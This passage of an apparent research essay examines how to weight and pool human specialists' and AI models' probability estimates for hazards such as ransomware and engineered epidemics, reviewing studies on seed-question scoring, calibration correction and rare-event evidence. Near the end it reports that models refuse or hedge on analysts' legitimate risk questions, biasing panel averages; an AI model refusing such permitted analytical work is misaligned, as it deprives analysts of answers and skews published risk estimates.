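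The Classical Model tends to put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, and more seeds make its weights more extreme. Zheng and Zhang average the log scores, so more seeds make the weights more reliable but not more extreme. Summing the log scores instead would make each model's weight proportional to the probability it gave to the whole set of answers. With the same losses, ten seeds would then give weights of about 0.85, 0.15 and 0.004, and a hundred would give Claude nearly all the weight. When Zheng and Zhang tried sharper versions of their rule on the panels with planted experts, moderate sharpening helped but extreme sharpening made the pool less robust.

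These results therefore support modest differences in weight based on performance on seed questions. They don't cover the concentrated weights that the Classical Model usually produces, or its calibration score, which would need estimates of quantities given as ranges.

Weighting is also easier on exam questions, because the right answer is always among the options and seeds drawn at random from the same subject as the targets are as representative as seeds can be. Both exams were public before the companies released these models, so some of the scores may reflect memorised answers. Zheng and Zhang acknowledge that the weights may not generalise if the seeds don't resemble the targets. For hazards, the experiment shows that seeds can identify a weak or broken model before it does harm, provided that the model performs poorly on them.

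The scrambling test checks whether the experts in a panel really differ. Nobody seems to have run it on language models. The models in the seven-model panel clearly differ, since their accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from 62% to 88% and hardly changed between splits. The test would be more useful for personas that share a base model, or for leading models that give ranges. Hobor and colleagues and Qin and Andriushchenko each put hundreds of questions to eleven models, so suitable answers already exist. In a mixed panel, the analyst should scramble the people and the models separately, or a difference between the two groups will look like a difference between individuals.

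### When a weaker source improves a stronger one

Adding a model to a human panel can improve the estimate even if the model is clearly worse than the panel. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out the condition for forecasts of events. Let g be the existing forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome (1 or 0). The pool is g + λ(f − g), where λ is the model's share. The expected squared error is lowest when

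λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²],

and the improvement over the existing forecast is then

E[(f − g)(g − y)]² / E[(f − g)²].

Including the model improves the combined estimate if the model tends to differ from the panel in the direction of the true value. If its disagreements with the panel are unrelated to the panel's errors, its best weight is zero, however large the disagreements are.

Tiwari and her co-authors tested combined estimates on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical method. They used four open models without web search. The best model had a Brier score of 0.095, about 25% worse than the 0.076 of the outside forecasts after recalibration. A pool of model and outside forecasts, with weights learned from earlier questions, scored 0.073, which was 3.35% better than the outside forecasts alone. On 1,173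 later questions held out for a final check, the gain was nearly as large, but its confidence interval included zero.

The models' share was larger when fewer people contributed to the outside forecast. It averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Elicitation panels have only a few members, which suggests that a model might add more to a panel than to a busy market. But the small crowds in this study were not panels of specialists, and their questions all had outcomes that could be used to estimate the weights.

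*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* gives a related reason not to judge models by markets alone. The average of its models had about twice the market's Brier score, although an earlier study had found that an LLM crowd performed about as well as a human one. The earlier study's human forecasters were volunteers who forecast once, without interacting, while a market price combines what many traders know and changes as they learn more. Most expert panels fall somewhere between those volunteers and a market.

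A stronger forecasting system can outperform the market price, and combining the two does not always help. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents search for news and forecast separately. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111 (lower is better). A pool that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either. On the market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075 and the market price 0.097, and adding the market price to the system's forecast made its score slightly worse.

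### Experiments with people and models

The largest of these experiments to use specialists comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had given for 2,133 written cases, along with lists from five LLMs for the same cases. A diagnosis at rank r on a list earned 1/r points, multiplied by the weight of the physician or model that produced the list. Groups of physicians and models did better than groups of either alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

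The reason was that physicians and models made different mistakes. Each model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and in those cases an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they put the same wrong diagnosis first less often than two models did.

Most of the physicians had diagnosed too few cases to be scored individually. Zöller and colleagues therefore gave all physicians one shared weight, based on their results as a group, and gave each model its own. The same approach would suit other mixed panels with few seed questions per person. The learned weights usually beat equal weights, but mixed groups also did well with equal weights.

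A plain average of human and AI judgments is not always more accurate than an average of AI judgments alone. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked models whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping one demographic group for another, and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study. In groups of eight, the plain average was right 65.2% of the time for models, 61.1% for people and 64.1% for a mixture. Replacing some of the models with less accurate people lowered accuracy slightly more than the added variety raised it. When they instead chose models with high MMLU scores and learned a weight for each group member from other headlines, the mixed groups reached 77.2% and the all-model groups 73.8%.

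*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a clearer failure of combining human and AI judgments. In a tournament to predict the success of new ventures, a combination of the best human's and best model's rankings correlated at 0.67 with actual outcomes, lower than the model's ranking alone. Combining them mostly pulled the ranking towards the human's, which was less accurate.

The same can happen without any AI. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) examined 16 weekly markets on American flu hospitalisations. Adding the market forecasts to a combination of epidemiological models brought a negligible gain, even with the best possible weights. This is one of the few examples that concerns an actual hazard, and the market forecasts seem to have contained almost no information that the models lacked.

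Models also improve, which changes what people can add. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, had neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models pick the genuine version of a research abstract from a pair. Adding a person improved every team of models. But the researchers deliberately chose models only a little better than the people, and they warn that the benefit may disappear with a far superior model. The models in the medical study are also old, so its results are better evidence that combining people and models helps when they make different mistakes than that today's models still make different mistakes from people.

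Adding models is not a reliable substitute for adding people. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, compared the best LLM forecaster in each of 16 groups with pairs of weaker ones. With learned weights, at least one pair matched or beat the best forecaster in 11 groups, though with about 70 pairs per group, some may have done so by luck. Using more than two models did not consistently help.

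### Pooling rules for a mixed panel

Suppose an analyst wants the probability that more than half of hospital ransomware attacks of a certain kind would succeed. In a linear pool, that probability is the weighted average of the panelists' probabilities, so the weighting rules are easy to compare.

Three specialists give estimates of 20%, 30% and 40%. The analyst also prompts company A's model under four personas and gets 6% each time, and company B's model under two and gets 15% both times. On ten seed questions, the specialist who estimated 20% has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.5. The specialist who estimated 30% scores 0.10 and 0.8, and company A's model scores 0.10 and 1.15 under every persona. Performance weighting excludes the specialist who estimated 40% and company B's model because each has a calibration score of 0.014, below the cut-off of 0.05.

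| Rule | Specialists' share of the weight | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Performance weights, every answer counted | 52% | 14% |
| Equal weights, every answer counted | 33% | 16% |
| Performance weights, each base model counted once | 81% | 19% |
| Separate pools, half the weight each | 50% | 20% |
| Equal weights, one vote per model family | 60% | 22% |
| Separate pools, three quarters to the specialists | 75% | 25% |
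| Models have no vote | 100% | 30% |

The answers are the same in every row, but the estimate ranges from 14% to 30% depending on the rule. An analyst who chose the rule after seeing the answers could get almost any estimate in that range, so it is important to choose the rule beforehand.

If every answer is counted, a model gets more weight when it answers under more personas, whether the weights are equal or based on performance. Adding ten personas of company A's model would lower the equal-weight estimate from 16% to 11%. Under performance weights, that model has 48% of the weight when counted four times and 19% when counted once.

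Performance weights are also sensitive to the cut-off. Raising it just above 0.10 would leave only the specialist who said 20%. With only ten seed questions, one or two lucky answers could determine whose estimate becomes the panel's.

Giving each model family one vote prevents multiple personas of the same model from counting as separate experts, and it requires no seed questions. It does not correct mistakes shared by models from different companies. The models can also still outvote the people, since adding models from eight more companies would reduce the specialists' share of the vote from 60% to 23%.

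An analyst can pool the people's answers and the models' answers separately, then average the two results with fixed weights. Adding models then changes the model pool's result but not its weight in the final estimate. The fixed weight also limits the models' influence: if they have a quarter of the weight, they can't move the pooled probability by more than 25 percentage points.

The weakness of this rule is that the share is a judgment. The effective number of experts gives a rough starting point. If errors had a correlation of 0.5 among the specialists and 0.8 among the six model answers, the specialists would count as 1.5 independent experts and the models as 1.2, so the specialists' share would be 56%. But that calculation assumes that all the answers have errors of the same typical size and that the two groups' errors are unrelated. The second assumption fails if a model has learned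 from the specialists' papers. Tiwari and her co-authors could learn the share from thousands of outcomes, but this is not possible for most hazards.

If a hazard panel is going to include models' judgments in its estimate, the best of these rules seems to be separate pools with a modest share for the models. The share is at least visible, and readers who disagree with it can recalculate the result with a different one. Performance weighting sets the models' share by formula, which makes it look more objective than it is.

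### Using a model without giving it a vote

The analyst can also keep the models out of the pool and use their estimates as a comparison or a source of evidence. In the example, the published estimate would be 30%, with a note that two models produced 6% and 15%. The gap is a reason to examine the arguments behind the estimates. The models' estimates may be based on better backups than the specialists assumed, or on a different reading of the question, as with the personas and the ransom payments in Lorenz and Fritz's study. If the models' output includes something the specialists missed, the specialists can change their answers.

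Some evidence suggests that this kind of help works. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate even when it was prompted to be overconfident. The study could not establish the reason for the improvement.

People who see a confident AI answer before forming their own may anchor on it, and the panel then loses the independence that made a second source worth having. A model that sees the human answer first becomes more accurate itself but adds less to the combined estimate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment in which showing models the median human forecast made them 17% to 28% more accurate. But when Tiwari and colleagues showed their models the outside forecast, the benefit of combining it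 with the models' own forecasts fell by about half. The analyst should therefore collect private answers from both people and models before showing either group the other's answers.

A model can also combine the judgments itself. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, gave a model the recent forecasts and errors of economists in a European Central Bank survey and asked it for a combined forecast. The model's stated task was only to combine the economists' forecasts, but the prompt also told it to take account of recent trends in the true values, which let it add a forecast of its own. It had to return a single number without showing the weights. For a hazard estimate that others must be able to check, a model could suggest weights and reasons, but the final number should be calculated with a published formula.

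### Correcting a model's ranges before pooling

If an AI model's ranges are consistently too narrow, the analyst can widen them before adding them to the pool. The Classical Model, by contrast, leaves every expert's answers as they are and changes only the weight each expert gets.

That rule makes sense for human experts. If the analyst doubles a specialist's range, the specialist can fairly say that the published answer is no longer theirs. An expert who expects the analyst to widen every range may give narrower ones to compensate. Ten seed questions are also too few to estimate a correction well, because a conformal correction of 90% ranges would depend on the single worst result.

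Leaving people's answers uncorrected is a defensible convention, but some statisticians would correct them, and that can also work. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002) proposed estimating experts' overconfidence from their past answers and adjusting for it. Hartley and French, in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, recalibrate judgments using seed questions, group experts whose answers are correlated, and compare the result with the Classical Model on the Delft data. A different Bayesian method, in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), had a better logarithmic score than the Classical Model on most of the Delft questions, although its advantage over the Classical Model was smaller than its advantage over equal weights or a randomly chosen expert.

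Most of the reasons for leaving a human expert's ranges uncorrected do not apply to a model. A model has no professional reputation to protect, and it can answer hundreds of seed questions (questions whose true answers are known). Engineers routinely correct an instrument that reads too low, and a model's ranges are closer to instrument readings than to a professional's signed opinion.

Correcting a model's overconfidence can greatly change its weight. In the earlier example, a specialist gives quantiles of 10, 40 and 80 and a model gives 30, 40 and 50, but the model's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. If the errors are roughly normal, the model's ranges need to be about twice as wide, or 20 to 60 in this case. Widening them lowers the model's information score from 1.15 to 0.56, but its weight would rise from 52% to 81% if the corrected ranges got the best possible bin counts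 on ten new seeds.

On questions similar to the seeds, that weight would be justified, because the model's corrected ranges would be well calibrated and narrower than the specialist's. On a hazard question where the model is more overconfident than usual, the correction would be too small and the weight too large, and both errors would push the pool in the same direction. This is another reason to fix the models' share in advance. The analyst should also use separate seeds for the correction and the score, since a model will look well calibrated on the questions used to correct it.

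The right correction depends on the form of the answer. Ranges for quantities are usually too narrow, though widening can't fix a range that is in the wrong place. Averaged probabilities of events are often too cautious, because averaging pulls them towards 50%. In *AIA Forecaster*, the average of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Multiplying its log odds by √3, which pushes every probability away from 50%, improved the score to 0.1076. When the researchers estimated the size of the correction from a different set of questions, they got only a little over half of that gain.

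That correction is risky for rare hazards. It lowers a forecast of 30% to 19%, which may well improve accuracy on everyday political and economic questions. But it also lowers a forecast of 1% nearly thirtyfold, to about 0.035%, and the Brier score used to justify the correction would hardly change. An analyst who wants to correct small probabilities needs seed questions about events that are just as rare.

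## Whether good scores on test questions carry over to hazard questions

Weights based on seed scores rest on the assumption that whoever does well on the seeds will also do well on the target question. For most hazards nobody can check this. The held-out tests on the Delft data show only that people who did well on some seeds also did well on other seeds from the same study.

In people, the skill plausibly carries over. A calibration score partly reflects a habit of giving wide or narrow ranges, and someone who gives narrow ranges about last year's infections will probably do the same about the next decade's. Language models seem less consistent. The models that Renda and colleagues tested gave ranges that were much too narrow for company finances and too wide for salaries. Models have also had little data to learn from on the subjects that hazard questions cover. Safety training may also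 make a model refuse a hazard question or hedge its answer, which it would not do with a test question about house prices.

The closest test in people comes from biosecurity. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The participants forecast the results of a laboratory trial and estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The researchers scored the forecasts on twelve questions whose answers were known by the end of the trial, using a rule that rewards accurate and informative quantiles. The 15 best scorers gave the outbreak a median probability of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all 77 participants.

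Selecting the top scorers did little to resolve the disagreement about the hazard. The quartiles of the whole group's estimates were 0.005% and 1%, and those of the top 15 were 0.01% and 0.725%, still a factor of about 70 apart. The top scorers may have been closer to the truth about the outbreak, but we can't tell from their scores on one trial.

### Predicting results that are already known

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz accept that nobody can score a model's hazard estimates directly, so they look for failures that would disqualify it as an estimator. The model's estimates should be accurate on similar quantities with known answers, and they should improve when the model gets more relevant evidence. Lorenz and Fritz count sensible reasoning and agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence.

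The procedure copies a Delphi study, with five personas as the experts and a model as the facilitator. The panel's answer is the mean or median of the personas' final estimates. If the personas gave quantiles, the answer is instead an equally weighted linear pool.

Lorenz and Fritz used the success rates of AI agents on three benchmarks of computer security tasks as the quantities with known answers. BountyBench has results for 10 agents on three types of task, Cybench for 20 agents and CyberGym for 23. In each test, as in the Cybench test described earlier, the panel estimated a hidden result from the other results and from descriptions of the agents and the benchmark. These tests used a single round and averaged the five answers, so they did not measure whether the discussion helps.

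| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true rates, GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with the true rates, Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Average error in percentage points, GPT-5.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Average error in percentage points, Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Average error from guessing the mean of the other results | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
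| Correlation within a type of task, full information | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Correlation within a type of task, names hidden | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.40 |

These are good results, and two open models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. But the BountyBench correlations somewhat overstate how well the panels predict. Agents repair flaws far more often than they detect them, so guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71.

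The accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks and left only the numbers. The negative correlations exaggerate how badly the panel did, because hiding a high result lowers the average of the remaining ones, and a panel that guesses near that average will guess too low when the hidden result is high. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing only the benchmark made almost no difference.

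So the panels did well because the models had detailed information about particular AI systems and could estimate how one of them compared with its rivals. The earlier checks for leaked answers suggest that they were not just reciting the results. Hazard questions rarely call for this skill. For example, there is no table of successful attack rates at 19 similar hospitals from which a panel could estimate the rate at a twentieth. On CyberGym, the largest deviation came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent in the table and the panel had to extrapolate, as it would for most hazards.

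The panelists' ranges of plausible values were much less reliable than their best guesses, containing the truth in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz call the estimates well calibrated in a different sense, which is that among results a panel put at around 30%, the average true rate was also close to 30%. They warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals. The experiment therefore supports trusting the models' best guesses on similar questions. Performance weights in the Classical Model, however, depend on how well experts state their uncertainty. This experiment hardly tests that skill, and in human experts, at least, accurate best guesses do little to predict it.

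### Comparing models with three human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also gave their AI panels the questions from three human studies. In the smallest, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, security experts started from a 25% chance that a criminal group would produce working malware without AI. They then estimated, for each of five increasingly difficult test tasks, how much that chance would rise if the group had an AI model that could solve the task. Human and AI estimates both rose with difficulty, from 27–34% for the easiest task to 38–82% for the hardest.

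The human experts worked in two groups, A and B, and the 16.6-point gap mentioned earlier was between them. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by only 5.0 points, and so from group B's by at least 11.6. Both groups had the same materials. Group A reasoned that an AI able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while group B reasoned that real operations are messier than puzzles. The model's closeness to group A is limited support for its estimates, because both would be making the same mistake if group B is right.

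The two groups are so far apart that an estimate can easily match one of them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues report that their AI estimator also aligned closely with one of two human groups, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues describe that estimator as consistent with the more conservative experts. GPT-5.1 matched the less conservative group. If these are the same two groups, as seems likely, two research teams found human support for contradictory estimates. Neither group had more than four members, and the researchers excluded two of the seven experts for misreading the question.

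In the second human study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues had nine specialists estimate ten quantities for a ransomware scenario at five levels of AI capability. The AI panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts, which have no upper limit. The table gives the medians after discussion for the highest capability level. The bottom row is the product of the two medians, which is only a rough guide to the median total.

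| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

A risk model multiplies these counts by the probability of success and the damage per attack, so two AI panels could agree exactly on the probability and still give total risks that differ by a factor of 19. The rationales would not help an analyst choose between the panels, because both panels cited the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 human and AI rationales by the kinds of argument used. The arguments explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the question explained.

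On the same study's ransom question, four of five personas on each model misread the question and used the wrong starting figure. Seed scores would not have revealed this error, because they measure performance on other questions. The Opus personas' written rationales did not reveal it either. The researchers found it only in the personas' longer reasoning traces, which they checked because the answers were far below the human ones. Without a human panel for comparison, the agreement of eight of the ten personas on a figure less than a third of the intended one would have looked reassuring. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of capability, but Opus 4.1 still reached 1.7 times GPT-5.1's or the experts' figures at the highest level.

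The third study asked 22 specialists how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. According to *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, the experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for snow accumulation, run-off and ice discharge, and answered seed questions that set their weights. Lorenz and Fritz pooled the human and AI answers with equal weights, so their comparison does not test whether seed scores carry over. The AI medians were closest to the human ones at short horizons. For 2300 under high warming, GPT-5.1's median was about half the human median, Opus 4.1's was much closer, and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6.

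Adding observations made after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. For 2300 under high warming, the median fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The new observations put each ice sheet only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres above its earlier trend, with margins of error larger than those differences. A downward revision is defensible if the earlier projection included faster ice loss over time, but a few years of data are weak grounds for cutting a projection for 2300 by a fifth. An estimator can respond to evidence in the right direction but far too strongly, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of this change is right.

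### Why agreement is not accuracy

If M is the model's estimate, H the human experts' estimate and T the truth, the model's error is

M − T = (M − H) + (H − T).

Comparing a model with experts measures only how far its estimates are from theirs. When the experts' own error is large, a model that agrees perfectly with them is equally wrong, and a model that disagrees may be better. Agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy if the model learned from the experts' papers.

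The laboratory trial in Parry and colleagues' survey shows how large the second term can be. It tested whether access to AI models helped novices to complete three laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would succeed, but only 5.2% did. If an AI panel had matched the human median, its forecast would have been about five times too high. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, had a median forecast of 40%. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16%, although the differences between the groups could have arisen by chance.

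Human experts can also underestimate AI. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median answer was after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025. People thus underestimated how well AI would do on a test about laboratory work and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory, so shifting every human forecast in the same direction could not have corrected both errors.

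Even the expert judgments used as the standard of comparison can be disputed. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) defends the ice-sheet team's earlier elicitation on the same subject against two other researchers' evaluation of how it combined the experts' uncertainty. Agreement with experts is a poor basis for weighting an AI system, though it is still useful for catching gross errors, as the ransom question showed.

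### Simulated experts in the cyber risk models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to fill in eight of their nine risk models. Each risk model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. Nine human specialists provided the estimates for the remaining model, which covers ransomware. Each had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, then do it again after discussion. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude under five personas and used one round, because a second had not noticeably changed the quality of the estimates.

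Murray, Barrett and colleagues tested whether the AI estimator could predict from a task's description how long human teams had taken to solve it, and whether its risk estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks an AI could solve. They also varied the attackers' skill and the strength of the defences to see whether the estimates moved in the right direction, and they compared the results with those of human groups. The estimator passed each test. When they based the same estimate on two different benchmarks, the answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. A specialist then read all the AI's estimates of the effect of AI and looked for implausible ones.

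Only the questions about how long a task takes to solve had known answers, and predicting those times is very different from predicting how many criminals will adopt a new tool. The other checks measure coherence, so an estimator that put every risk ten times too low could pass most of them.

The comparison with the nine specialists exposed problems that the checks had missed. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the total increase in risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times the AI's. The AI also sometimes estimated a lower risk when the attacker had a more capable tool, although its instructions said that the better tool could do everything the other could. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of quantities were lower than those of these nine experts, while Claude Opus 4.1's, in Lorenz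 and Fritz's experiment, were much higher than those of the same nine, so an analyst could not use a single adjustment to correct both models.

In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk fell when criminals gained access to AI. Part of the reason was that the model thought the tools would get in the attackers' way. The other part was a side effect of narrow ranges. The researchers turned each range for a quantity into a distribution whose mean is

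(a + 4m + b)/6,

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the estimate without AI is 1, 2 and 20 attackers, which has a mean of 4.8. If the model thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 2.5 but gives a range of only 1.5 to 4, the mean falls to 2.6. The model's best guess has gone up by a quarter and the calculated risk has nearly halved. With hazards, where much of the expected harm lies in the upper tail, overconfidence can make an estimate too low as well as too certain.

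Kandris, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a very different field. In *Evaluating LLM-assisted elicitation of conditional probabilities in causal networks*, they used AI models to supply the probabilities in a network that describes how green spaces and drainage affect city flooding and heat. The models' answers were coherent and barely changed from run to run. Some still differed from the experts' answers, and in some of the stress tests the errors spread to everything downstream. Kandris and colleagues recommend using the models for a first draft that experts then supervise. Murray, Quarks and colleagues similarly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

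### How far people disagree about an epidemic

A human-caused epidemic is a good example of a hazard for which there is no score to rely on. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Their median was 1.25% if AI gave half of non-experts an advanced laboratory ability, but 0.4% if companies also secured their models and suppliers of genetic material screened their customers. The superforecasters' results were similar.

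The medians agree, but individual answers differ widely. In Parry and colleagues' survey, which asked about almost the same event and year, the quartiles differed by a factor of 200, and half of the participants gave answers outside that range. An AI panel could give almost any answer from one in twenty thousand to one in a hundred and still be close to the answers of some serious human forecasters.

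Superforecasters and specialists had disagreed more in an earlier tournament. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than the specialists. The exception was natural pathogens, where the superforecasters' median was 1% and the specialists' was 0.85%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the specialists' median forecast for an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 10.25%, and that only about one in ten superforecasters gave a higher figure. The two groups disagreed much more about engineered pandemics, which lack the long historical record that natural pathogens have.

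Performance weighting would favor the superforecasters, who have better records and came closest in the laboratory trial. The specialists can reply that those records come from questions, often about politics, that resolved within a few years, and that knowledge of biology may matter more for an unprecedented event. Both positions depend on how well skill carries over to hazard questions, and neither group's record on other questions can settle that.

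### The arithmetic of rare events

For rare events, an analyst would have to wait too long to learn from outcomes which forecaster was right. If an event has probability p on each of n independent occasions, the probability that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 20 occasions, this is 0.82 if p is 1% and 0.98 if p is 0.1%. If one forecaster says 1%, another says 0.1%, and the event never happens in those 20 occasions, that record is only 1.2 times as probable under the second forecast as under the first, although the forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

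This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly a record favours one forecast over another. Each occasion without an event multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. To reach 20 to 1, the number of occasions has to be

n = ln 20 / [ln(0.999) − ln(0.99)] ≈ 331.

For rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, the answer is about 3,300.

A single event in 331 occasions cuts the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower forecast from 20 to 2. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, there is a 28% chance of at least one event in that many occasions. So an analyst who has waited through hundreds of occasions may still be unable to tell which forecaster was better.

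Each year provides one test of forecasts for the human-caused outbreak. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the lower-quartile forecast of the annual risk was 0.005% and the upper-quartile forecast was 1%. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 300 years without an outbreak to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

Asking a model more questions doesn't solve this, because there are too few outcomes to check the answers against. An analyst can ask a model about 331 different rare events in the same year, but that tests the model's probabilities only as a set. A model might be right about industrial accidents and wrong by a factor of ten about epidemics, and the set would contain too few epidemics to reveal the error.

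A better use of a model's ability to answer many questions is to ask it for rates of rare events that somebody has already measured over a very large number of cases, such as equipment failures per million hours of use. The true answer is a number, so the analyst can ask for quantiles and score them as usual. These seed questions would at least show whether a model can distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, though they would still come from subjects with good records.

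### Splitting a hazard into steps

Although the whole hazard may be untestable, some of the steps that lead to it may not be. The cyber models assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does, which gives

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × …

An analyst can look for data on each step, write seed questions close to that step, or run an experiment. The laboratory trial was an experiment on one step towards a human-caused outbreak. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with or without AI models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. The success rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial used AI models from the summer of 2025, so it is not evidence about today's models.

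The result surprised most of the forecasters but barely changed their estimates of the hazard. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their probability of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate was 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that an outbreak depended mostly on things other than laboratory skill. Some of these, such as how many people want to cause one, are much harder to test.

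When a hazard's probability is estimated by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, the errors multiply too. Suppose a hazard has five steps, and an estimator's probability for each is typically off by a factor of 1.5, in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.5. If one model supplies all five probabilities and errs in the same direction each time, the product is off by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Giving different steps to different base models or people should help to the extent that their errors differ.

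The steps may also depend on one another. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. Each step has an average success rate of 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true rate of succeeding at both steps is 41%, because the groups that succeed at the first are mostly the skilled ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for each probability given that the previous step succeeded, but the estimator has to take that condition into account. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence and that the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from ten with five quantities to 45 with ten. They add that models of selected scenarios leave out the scenarios nobody thought of, so the total may be only a lower bound on the risk.

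In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online discussion of the cyber models, a critic guesses that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than having them estimate each step. Someone on the modelling side concedes that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation, since some experts thought the test task they saw had little to do with the step they had to estimate. The critic could be right about accuracy, but a direct estimate of the outcome gives nobody anything to test. When experts estimate each step, a trial can show that one step's number is wrong, as it did for the novices.

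Analysts can also use steps to test how well a model's score carries over. Instead of splitting the seeds at random, they could compute the model's weight from steps with plenty of published data and check it on steps where the data are sparse or unpublished. If the model's coverage drops, for example from 85% to 50%, the weight should not be applied to the hazard itself. If coverage stays about the same, the case for using the weight is stronger, though an untestable hazard still differs from even the least documented step in the test.

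### Refusals and conflicts of interest

Companies train their models to refuse some questions about weapons and cyberattacks, and a risk analyst's questions can look similar. Seed questions taken from official statistics will not show how often models refuse the analyst's questions. Refusals can bias the panel's average because the missing answers may not be typical. Suppose three models would put a hazard's probability at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, but the third refuses because it classifies the subject as too dangerous. The average falls from 0.8% to 0.2%, so the published estimate makes the hazard look less likely than it would if all three had answered.

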